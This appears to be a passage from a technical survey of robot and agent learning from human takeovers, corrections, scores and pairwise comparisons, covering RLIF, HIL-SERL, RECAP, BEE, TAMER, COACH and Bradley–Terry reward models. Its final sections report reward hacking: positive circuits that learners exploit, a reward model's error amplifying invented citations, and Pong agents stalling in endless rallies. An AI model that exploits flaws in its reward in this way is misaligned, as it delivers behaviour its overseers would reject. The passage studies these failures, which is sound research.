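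However, the proof assumes that a learner that acted exactly like the teacher would face only random takeovers. The same is true in the simulations, where the teacher deliberately steps in only if its own action is better. The learner can therefore exceed the teacher under this reward, but it doesn't have to. The proof also places the teacher's policy within δε/(1 − γ) of the learner's. If that margin is small, the learner cannot be far above the teacher, and if it is large, the bound guarantees little, so the theorem does not explain a rise from 20 to 103 in either case.

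The starting data may be part of the explanation. Every method began with 10 to 50 expert demonstrations, and RLIF gave each step in them a reward of 0, the highest available. The real-robot tests, however, began with only five poor demonstrations. A person then supervised an arm as it tried to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

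### Whether people step in for the right reasons

RLIF assumes that a takeover follows a bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people who supervised a simulated robot through three tasks. The study trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function to rate the robot's actions. Under RLIF's model, actions in states where people took over should have been rated lower than the others, but the ratings were nearly identical. People tended to respond to progress over several steps, taking over after the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had started to fall. The last action before a takeover is therefore often no worse than the ones before it, yet RLIF gives it the whole penalty.

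In a second test, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the allowed number of steps, while HG-DAgger made some progress. The study was small, but its result was the opposite of the one with simulated teachers.

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Q-OIL, that bases a reward on what the person does after taking over. The robot gets a bonus for actions like the person's corrections, which encourages it to explore in that direction, and a separate reward for completing the task. If the bonus spread back to earlier actions, the robot would also learn to value the mistakes that led to the takeover, so Q-OIL keeps two value functions. One includes the bonus and is used to choose actions, while the other leaves it out and estimates the value of future states. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer. On real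 robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the comparison methods, though one person supervised all the training.

Late takeovers are a second difficulty. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many participants waited until the end of the task to step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators, so the same behaviour could earn a penalty from one person and none from another. Missed corrections matter too, because RLIF gives the top reward to every step that nobody interrupts. Wang and colleagues found that people missed more failures when the robot was usually wrong.

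Penalising more steps before each takeover would reach earlier mistakes, but it would also punish harmless actions. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, instead ask the person roughly how much error they had tolerated before stepping in. Their algorithm compares short stretches of behaviour. A stretch that made a tolerant supervisor step in must contain more error than one that an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor let pass. The algorithm learns a penalty for each action from many such comparisons and trains the policy to keep this penalty low, even in states where nobody gave a correction. In simulated driving, this method led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

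Engineers can also standardise when operators take over. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) has operators complete the first three to five attempts themselves, then let the robot explore even after a severe deviation, stepping in early only if the same deviation has happened twice in the same place. This protocol suits methods with a separate reward for the task, but it would give RLIF misleading rewards because the operator lets the first serious mistakes pass. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by having a learned program decide when to take over, what corrective action to take and when to return control, with a person ready to step in if needed for safety.

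### Adding a reward for the task

A badly timed takeover does less damage when the reward comes from the outcome of the task, because the takeover no longer defines what counts as good. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that combining takeovers with an outcome-based reward could work on real robots. In its system, HIL-SERL, a person first operates the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples gives a reward when the task is complete and nothing otherwise. The person also gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble. Half of the data used in training comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half comes from a record of everything that happened during the robot's attempts.

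The value function determines which of these actions the learner favours, so the learner can drop a correction when it finds a better action. Discounting also gives it an incentive to succeed sooner, which a copying learner lacks. With γ = 0.99, success after 50 steps is worth 0.61, and success after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt on tasks that included inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. It used HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a comparable number of takeovers, except on two fast tasks that were unsuited to corrections, where it used plain cloning. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. Without corrections, even 200 demonstrations led to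 only 48% success at inserting memory cards and none at assembling a car dashboard, though the robot still learned to flip an object in a pan.

Long takeovers can also mislead this kind of learner. If the robot makes a mistake and the person then finishes the task, the reward for success can raise the estimated value of the mistake. The 2024 HIL-SERL paper therefore warns operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining a task reward with a form of RLIF's penalty. It lowers the estimated value of up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover, relative to an action learned from successful human experience. On five real tasks, it reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training.

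Later tests have also shown that HIL-SERL needs a lot of practice. It failed to learn with the smaller amount of practice allowed in the Q-OIL study with four people, and in another 2026 comparison it never succeeded at two long tasks after 45 to 90 attempts. The second comparison favoured methods that started from a pretrained robot model, while HIL-SERL had to learn its policy from scratch.

### RECAP: marking which actions were better than expected

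Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied reinforcement learning to a large vision-language-action model. Their method, RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), pools demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that label:

- −1 for every step before the last;
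- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeded;
- a large negative number for the last step if it failed.

The total reward of a successful attempt is thus minus the number of steps it took. A second network, the value function, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction, so it estimates how many steps remain until success. RECAP uses these estimates to calculate the advantage of an action from what happens over the next 50 steps:

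advantage = rewards over 50 steps + value after them − value before them

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 400 steps. If it predicts 330 more after the next 50 steps, the robot has gained time, and the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20. If it predicts 380 more instead, the advantage is −50 − 380 + 400 = −30. The advantage compares those 50 steps with the average behaviour in the pooled data, which includes data from people and earlier versions of the policy.

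The policy then trains on all the data by supervised learning, with a text label as an extra input. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts count as positive. The policy learns what both kinds of action look like, but it always receives the positive label when it runs, so it can use failed attempts without imitating them.

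RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts, rather than penalising the takeover. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. For the corrected actions, RECAP relies on the teacher as fully as HG-DAgger does, so the improvement beyond the teacher has to come from the robot's own attempts. Amin and colleagues write that corrections help to fix large mistakes and guide exploration, but that interrupting a robot is disruptive and cannot teach subtle qualities such as speed.

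Tests of the model covered three kinds of work and measured *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. In the main comparison, the starting point was the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

- *Espresso.* The robot had to make a double shot on a commercial machine within 200 seconds. RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.
- *Varied laundry.* The test item was a button-up shirt, with a limit of 500 seconds. Throughput again more than doubled and failures fell by about half, but this was the one task where success stayed below about 90%.
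- *T-shirts and shorts.* Success was already high, so the main gain was speed. Throughput rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each.
- *Box assembly.* The robot folded, labelled and stacked cardboard boxes in a factory. Throughput dropped after the first round and doubled after the second, and success at folding and at labelling reached about 90%.

The result for T-shirts and shorts is the clearest evidence that the reward itself helps, because that training used no corrections. The robot was already nearly as fast as the people who gave the demonstrations, and they found it hard to correct. The other tasks used both corrections and autonomous attempts, and the experiments did not measure how much each contributed.

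### BEE: trusting corrections where people are consistent

A correction can be reliable in one respect and arbitrary in another. Someone who guides a charger into a phone may always bring it to the same height but turn the wrist differently each time. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this on a seven-joint robot arm. The spread of people's corrections was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one.

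BEE starts from a vision-language-action model whose weights stay fixed. The model proposes an action and a small policy adjusts it. When a person steps in, BEE stores both the proposal and the correction. From these pairs, a *correction model* learns to predict how a person would change a given proposal and, for each dimension of the action, how much such changes vary. The learner then looks for the action with the highest estimated value, while training pushes it to satisfy this limit:

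average over all dimensions of (learner's action − predicted correction)² / σ² ≤ ε

Here σ is the predicted spread for that dimension, and ε is a fixed limit, 0.3 in the phone-charging task. A difference of 0.1 from the predicted correction adds 1 to the sum if σ is 0.1, but only 0.11 if σ is 0.3. So the learner must stay close to the predicted correction where people agree, but can follow the task reward where they vary. A second term keeps the learner from moving too far from the original proposal.

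Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with the fixed model alone and with two other ways of improving it, RLT and DSRL. RLT also uses corrections, but it stores them in place of the model's proposals and does not account for how consistent they are. DSRL uses no corrections and searches for better inputs to the fixed model. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts per task.

| Task | Fixed model | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
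|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The charger and cloth figures cover only the final, precise phase of the task. Every method had only 90 attempts on each real task and 45 in simulation. With about three times as much online practice, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster.

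On the charger task, DAgger lowered the success rate from the fixed model's 90% to 63.3%, because it imitated corrections that were less reliable than the policy it was meant to improve. Tests that removed parts of BEE also support its central idea. When every dimension had the same weight, BEE did as well on the charger task but much worse on the snack packet task, where the fixed model never succeeded and the learner depended more on corrections.

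Some of these tests still required a lot of human control. During training on the cloth task, the operator controlled the robot for 65% of the steps, compared with 85% under RLT. The predicted spread is less reliable where there are few corrections. Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to later work. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of quality, because if an operator repeats a bad habit in every correction, the limit will be tightest around that habit.

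## How does an agent learn from a person who scores its behaviour?

Scores require less skill from a teacher than corrections or takeovers, since a person only has to press one button for good behaviour and another for bad. People use scores to comment on the latest action, to hint at the next one and to encourage a learner that is improving. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so using the scores as its reward often fails, even with careful teachers. An algorithm that learns from scores therefore needs an assumption about what the teacher means by them, and the main algorithms differ mostly in that assumption.

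### What people do with a reward button

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could teach only by using the mouse to send a score between −1 and +1, either for the situation as a whole or for one object. Sophie treated every score as a reward for what had just happened and learned by *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. All but one participant succeeded in teaching the task.

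The instructions described the scores as feedback, but many people used them to guide Sophie's next action. When Sophie faced the shelf, a positive score for the empty bowl or baking tray could only mean that she should use it next. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such scores, but Q-learning credited them to the action Sophie had just taken. Being able to click on an object to score it may have encouraged these hints, so they might be rarer with a plain button.

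The scores were also mostly positive (69.8% on average), and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to motivate her, or that they gave up on punishment because she did not visibly react to it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same tendency in 46 people who taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The 46 included eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

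Finally, people changed how they scored as they worked out what kind of learner they had. Thomaz and colleagues expected people to score less often over time, but the number of scores per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. They also tried scoring single objects at first, but often stopped when this seemed to make no difference.

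### Payment or message?

A dog that gets a biscuit for an action may repeat the action because it wants another biscuit, or because it takes the biscuit as a sign that the action was right. If the task is a single action, such as sitting, the dog behaves the same either way. Its behaviour differs in a longer task, where a dog that wants biscuits can go back and repeat the steps that earned them.

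Ho, Littman and colleagues used this difference in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) to test which kind of learner people have in mind. A virtual dog had to follow a path around the edge of a garden, on a grid of nine tiles, and enter a house. In the first experiment, 39 people each scored 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers added up the scores for a loop of six moves that follows the path for three steps and cuts back through the garden to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that maximised its total score could repeat the loop forever and never enter the house.

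Most participants (92%) said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. They also scored in different ways. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. Only one person's scores suited a learner that maximises reward.

Most people still gave the loop a positive total after seeing a dog learn. In the second experiment, 37 people each taught one dog over eight game days, and a script made the dog improve whatever they did. When the dog walked the loop on the last day, it earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 totals were positive.

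A larger 2019 study by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, continued the lessons for longer. After seven days of perfect performance, the average total for the loop was 0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero. The rewards for correct steps had shrunk but not disappeared.

The same study then replaced the scripted dog with six learning algorithms, and each of 180 people taught one of them. Four of the learners tried to maximise their total score, and two treated each score as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. People could teach the whole task to the two that treated scores as evidence. The maximisers learned to stay on the path, but most did not learn to enter the house, because they could collect more reward outside. Their teachers did not reduce the rewards that the learners were exploiting. All six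 could learn the task, since simulated teachers succeeded by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing mistakes. Results were similar in two more experiments with 180 people each, one in which the learners never acted at random and one in which they appeared on screen as children.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) offers a theoretical reason to treat a teacher's scores as messages about behaviour rather than as rewards to collect. A father may praise his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get praise, she will stop when he leaves the room, but if she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she can keep doing it. Treating scores as rewards also creates more work for the teacher, who has to find every loop of actions that the learner can repeat to gain reward and add enough punishment to cancel the gain.

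### TAMER: predicting the teacher's score

If a score is a comment on an action, the learner does not have to add scores up over time. It can learn to predict them. This is the idea behind TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced with a Tetris player. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It reads any score, h, that the teacher has given since the last step.
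2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the score that its model predicted for the recent action, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It uses the model to predict a score, Ĥ(s, a), for every action available in the current state.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted score.

The agent ignores a score of zero because the teacher may have looked away, or may have stopped scoring because they are satisfied. It also ignores future scores when choosing an action, because TAMER assumes that the teacher considered the action's long-term effects before scoring it. The best action is therefore the one that the teacher would score highest now. The model's predicted scores can be wrong as long as they rank the actions as the teacher would.

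An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted score can still explore, because the teacher's feedback changes those predictions. When the agent does something wrong, the teacher gives it a negative score, which lowers the prediction for that action. If this happens enough times, another action will have the highest prediction, and the agent will try it. This works only if the teacher knows about the better action, or at least knows that the current one is bad.

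### Which action was the score for?

A Tetris agent makes less than one decision per second, so a teacher can score each one before the next. In faster tasks, the agent takes several actions before the teacher reacts. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) therefore divides each score among recent actions. Each action's share is the probability that the teacher was reacting to it, calculated from a probability distribution for the teacher's reaction time.

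In one driving task, a new action began about every 0.15 seconds, and the researchers assumed that the person's score was equally likely to follow the behaviour it judged by any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Under that assumption, a score that arrives just as an action ends applies to earlier actions, because the latest one began only about 0.15 seconds before.

| When the action took place | Overlap with the range from 0.2 to 0.6 s | Share of the credit |
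|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 37.5% |

The model then compares the score with the average of its predictions for these actions, weighted by their shares. If it predicted 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three actions that get credit, in the order of the table, the weighted average is 0.45. A score of +1 leaves an error of 0.55, so the model raises all three predictions, mostly for the two actions with the larger shares. Some of the credit goes to actions the teacher did not mean, but over many scores the right ones should receive most of it.

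### What TAMER achieved

In Knox and Stone's 2009 paper, nine people trained Tetris agents. After two practice runs each, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The other methods in the comparison had hardly begun to learn by then, but several cleared far more lines with more practice.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
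|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The agent improved quickly at first from the human scores, but its performance reached only a low peak. Most teachers stopped scoring by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better.

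In the driving task, called Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. Nineteen people taught agents to do this. Over the first five attempts, their agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement learning program tuned for 20 attempts, and after that they did about as well. Agents with the five best teachers stayed ahead of the program, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

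These early agents used simple linear models and features chosen by hand. In 2018, Warnell and colleagues replaced the linear model with a deep neural network in *Deep TAMER*, which allowed the agent to learn the Atari game Bowling from images of the screen. After 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent played better than people did. Deep TAMER kept TAMER's assumption about what a score means.

### Positive circuits

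TAMER gives future rewards less weight than is usual in reinforcement learning. When a program supplies the reward, designers rarely set the discount factor γ, which determines that weight, below 0.9. Knox and Stone noted in 2014 that nearly all earlier projects with human scores had discounted the future more heavily, with values from 0 to 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value.

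A teacher's scores can create *positive circuits*, loops of behaviour that an agent can repeat to keep gaining reward. Suppose a teacher gives +2 for each step toward a goal and −1 for each step away, and the attempt ends at the goal. Although these scores show which way to go, an agent that steps away and back again earns −1 + 2 = +1, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

Take an agent one step from the goal. If it finishes, it earns 2 and the rewards stop. If it paces away and back for ever, the total value is

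−1 + 2γ − γ² + 2γ³ − … = (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor (γ) | Value of finishing | Value of pacing for ever | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | Finishes |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | Finishes |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4.2 | Paces |
| 0.99 | 2 | 49.2 | Paces |

The switch comes at a γ of about 0.82. To fix the problem with a reward for reaching the goal, the teacher would have to give more than 49 when γ = 0.99, and no finite reward is large enough when γ = 1. The teacher could instead punish each step away by at least 2, but would have to do the same for every other loop in the task. The loop in the dog experiments is also a positive circuit.

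Knox and Stone first tested this on Mountain Car. They took models of 19 teachers' scores from the TAMER experiment and trained new agents to maximise the predicted scores at different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as the task allowed, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. These agents collected more reward than the short-sighted agents did while driving in circles. However, the teachers had scored a short-sighted agent and might have scored a far-sighted one differently.

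In the second experiment, 42 people taught agents that used the tested discount factor from the start. Each agent had to navigate a 30-square maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. As the discount factor rose, fewer agents reached the goal five times, and the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance. The agents learned 42 models of their teachers' scores, and 35 of these contained at least one positive circuit.

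The teachers tried to adapt. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and the agents that succeeded were those with the most negative scores. One teacher of an agent with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, half of the teachers who gave mostly negative scores created a positive circuit.

### Letting the agent start again

The circuit is attractive because reaching the goal ends the rewards. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task *continuing*. When the agent reaches the goal, it reappears at the start, and rewards from the next round count toward the value of finishing this one. In the example, an agent that keeps completing the course now earns +2 on every step, while one that paces earns +0.5 on average, so finishing is the better choice even for a far-sighted agent.

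With 107 teachers, agents in the continuing version did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, but the far-sighted agents, those with higher discount factors, had learned more about the task. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of agents that had reached the goal five times. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. A far-sighted agent can therefore learn the goal from human scores, as well as a route to it.

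The remedy would not help with a teacher who rewards every move along the path equally, as 17 people did in the first dog experiment, because walking back and forth then earns as much as finishing. It also relied on a small maze, where the program could update the value of every square many times per step. In larger tasks, an agent has to concentrate on the states near its current position. When Knox and Stone gave the agent this restriction, it took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 without it. They suspect that a steady flow of positive scores made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, which started with a value of zero.

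### The same action, a different score

TAMER and the far-sighted agents learn a model of the score for each action in each state, which works best if the score stays roughly the same. Knox and Stone expected teachers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they gave recent scores more weight. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed that a person's view of the learner can even change a score from positive to negative.

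Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. A "bad" dog cut straight across them, an "alright" dog took a safe detour and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. Participants knew which kind of dog they had and watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour. The table shows the scores for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

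| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised a step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that a score resembles an action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value under the learner's current policy. Suppose an action is worth 5 in expected total reward and the current policy averages 3, so the action's advantage is +2. Later the learner discovers an action worth 7 and chooses each of the two half the time. The policy now averages 6, so the first action's advantage is −1, though its value is still 5.

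The study supports the general idea better than the exact formula. Under the formula, the good dogs should have got the lowest scores because their behaviour had become worse. The alright dogs repeated their usual behaviour, so their advantage was about zero, but they got the lowest average score, although the difference between the two groups was not reliable. Participants may also have been scoring the detour against the ideal route.

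Teachers can give advantage-like scores only if they can tell how good the learner currently is. The dog experiments suggest they can. In the 2019 study, people's daily ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its real ability, with an average correlation of 0.95. People judged its improvement since the day before less accurately, with a correlation of 0.44.

### COACH: using the score to change the policy

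MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Instead of learning to predict scores, it uses each one directly to change the policy:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the size of the learning step and f is the teacher's score. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of the action just taken. A positive score moves θ in that direction, and a negative score moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions a larger change each time, which makes up for how seldom the learner tries them.

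Suppose the policy chooses between action A, worth 5, and action B, worth 1, and its only adjustable number is the probability of A, now 0.5. The policy's average is 3, and the teacher scores each action by its difference from that average, so A gets +2 and B gets −2. With α = 0.01, taking A raises its probability by 0.01 × 2/0.5 = 0.04. Taking B lowers B's probability by the same amount, so A rises to 0.54 in both cases. When the policy chooses A 75% of the time, the average is 4 and A scores only +1. When it always chooses A, the score is zero and learning stops.

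If the scores equal the advantage, the average change to the policy follows the direction that increases the expected total reward fastest. This brings the policy to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Under this basic rule, a teacher can add the same bonus to the score of every action in a state without affecting the average change.

The version for robots allows for the person's reaction time by applying each score to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of earlier actions that lets one score affect several of them. The influence of an ordinary score of +1 or −1 halves with about every half second further back in the record. A special score of +4 can reward a long sequence of actions, because its influence halves only after reaching back almost four minutes.

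With this version, one of the authors trained a small wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. In one of them, the robot first learned to follow a ball. The teacher then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave +4 for the whole trip, after which the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons, and it tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones.

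MacGlashan and colleagues attributed the forgetting to how TAMER uses the scores. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving it a burst of rapid rewards, which TAMER added together. They also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the teacher gave it a single reward for this, it drove off. The new score was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its rating of staying still until moving forward was rated higher. Under COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely. The demonstration is weak evidence about ordinary users because the only teacher knew how the algorithms worked.

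### What happens when the assumption is wrong

People do not all give advantages. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined COACH with three kinds of feedback that a teacher might choose:

- *reward feedback*, a score for the immediate result of the action;
- *policy feedback*, which is 1 if the action is the one the teacher wanted and 0 if it is not;
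- *advantage feedback*, a score relative to the learner's current policy.

They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with the first two, because it leaves out the discount factor, γ. Suppose turning left earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, while turning right earns 10 now and nothing later. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as though γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is below 0.6 and right is better.

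Their variant, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), multiplies the score at step t by γᵗ and does not decay the trace. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. But the policy-gradient result they rely on guarantees convergence only to a local optimum or a saddle point, and at a saddle point learning can stall short of an optimum. Each proof also assumes that the teacher uses only one kind of feedback and applies it consistently.

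The proof for policy feedback also does not cover tasks that end at the goal, because it sums a score of 1 over infinitely many steps. In such a task, scoring 1 for a step toward the goal and 0 for a step away would again create a positive circuit. With γ = 0.99, pacing back and forth would earn a return of about 50, while finishing would earn only 1.

In a simulated grid, with feedback computed rather than given by human teachers, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with policy, reward and advantage feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback, had difficulty with advantage feedback and failed with reward feedback. Shah and colleagues note that people seldom give reward feedback, according to the 2019 dog experiments.

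A human score therefore depends on the action, on what the learner usually does and on what the teacher hopes the score will achieve, so it is not a fixed reward function that an algorithm only has to uncover. The table lists what each algorithm assumes about human scores, along with a kind of score that can mislead that algorithm.

| Algorithm | Assumed meaning of a score | Scores that can mislead it |
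|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | An amount of reward to add up over time | Praise for every correct step in a task that ends at the goal |
| TAMER | A rating of the action that already allows for its later effects | Praise that shrinks as the learner improves |
| COACH | How much the action improves on the current policy | Scores for immediate results, when later rewards should count for less |
| E-COACH | Any one of the three kinds of feedback, given consistently | Hints about the next action, or a change from one kind of feedback to another |

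An algorithm can also learn some of a teacher's habits along with the task. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL, which can estimate how often a teacher gives explicit praise or punishment. The estimate helps interpret silence, which suggests success if the teacher usually punishes mistakes, but failure if the teacher usually praises success. SABL still assumes that the scores do not depend on the learner's current policy. Designers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to compare two attempts instead of scoring them, since comparisons don't require a consistent scale.

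## Why must a learned reward be checked on the learner's own behaviour?

Reinforcement learning can take millions of steps, far more than a person could judge. The usual solution is a *reward model*, which learns from a small sample of the teacher's judgements and predicts the rest. TAMER learned from scores, while most later work uses comparisons. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the teacher has judged, but training pushes the learner toward whatever the model rates highest. If the teacher stops judging the learner's behaviour as it changes, the learner can settle on behaviour that the model rates highly but the teacher would reject.

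### From comparisons to rewards

The teacher sees two attempts, A and B, such as two video clips of a robot or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, assumes that each attempt has a reward r and that the chance of picking A depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the teacher's choices as likely as possible. The loss for one comparison is

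−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. If the teacher picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the teacher picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap about 2.7 times as strongly. When teachers pick A 73 times out of 100, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1. If teachers also prefer B to a third attempt, C, 73% of the time, C gets a reward of 0. Without any direct comparison of A and C, the model then predicts that 88% would prefer A.

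Adding 10 to every reward would leave all these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. When a program that knew the true reward replaced the person, learning from its comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than fitting its exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, where the program reported little more than whether a reward was positive or negative, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

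Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. The model added up its predicted rewards for the steps in a clip to get the clip's reward, so over many comparisons it could learn which steps mattered. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Another 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody had written a reward for.

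### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model usually learns first from comparisons of attempts by an early policy. Training then changes the policy, so the model has to score attempts from a different distribution. This is covariate shift again, but while a behaviour clone drifts into unfamiliar states by accident, training on a learned reward moves the learner toward them, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish an attempt that the model overrates from an excellent one.

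Engineers who train language models usually limit this movement with a penalty. The learner maximises the predicted reward r minus τ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects this reweighting to the classical treatment of covariate shift, in which errors count more where the new distribution puts more weight.

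Suppose one response in 1,000 from the starting model contains an invented citation, and the reward model wrongly gives these responses a reward of 4 and all others 0. With τ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an invented citation by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the share of responses containing one rises from 0.1% to 75%. The reward model's error would barely affect a test on held-out comparisons from the starting model, because only about one pair in 500 would include an invented citation.

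### What happened when the comparisons stopped

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, though less often as it went on. In one experiment, they instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, and the agents trained on the resulting reward model did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

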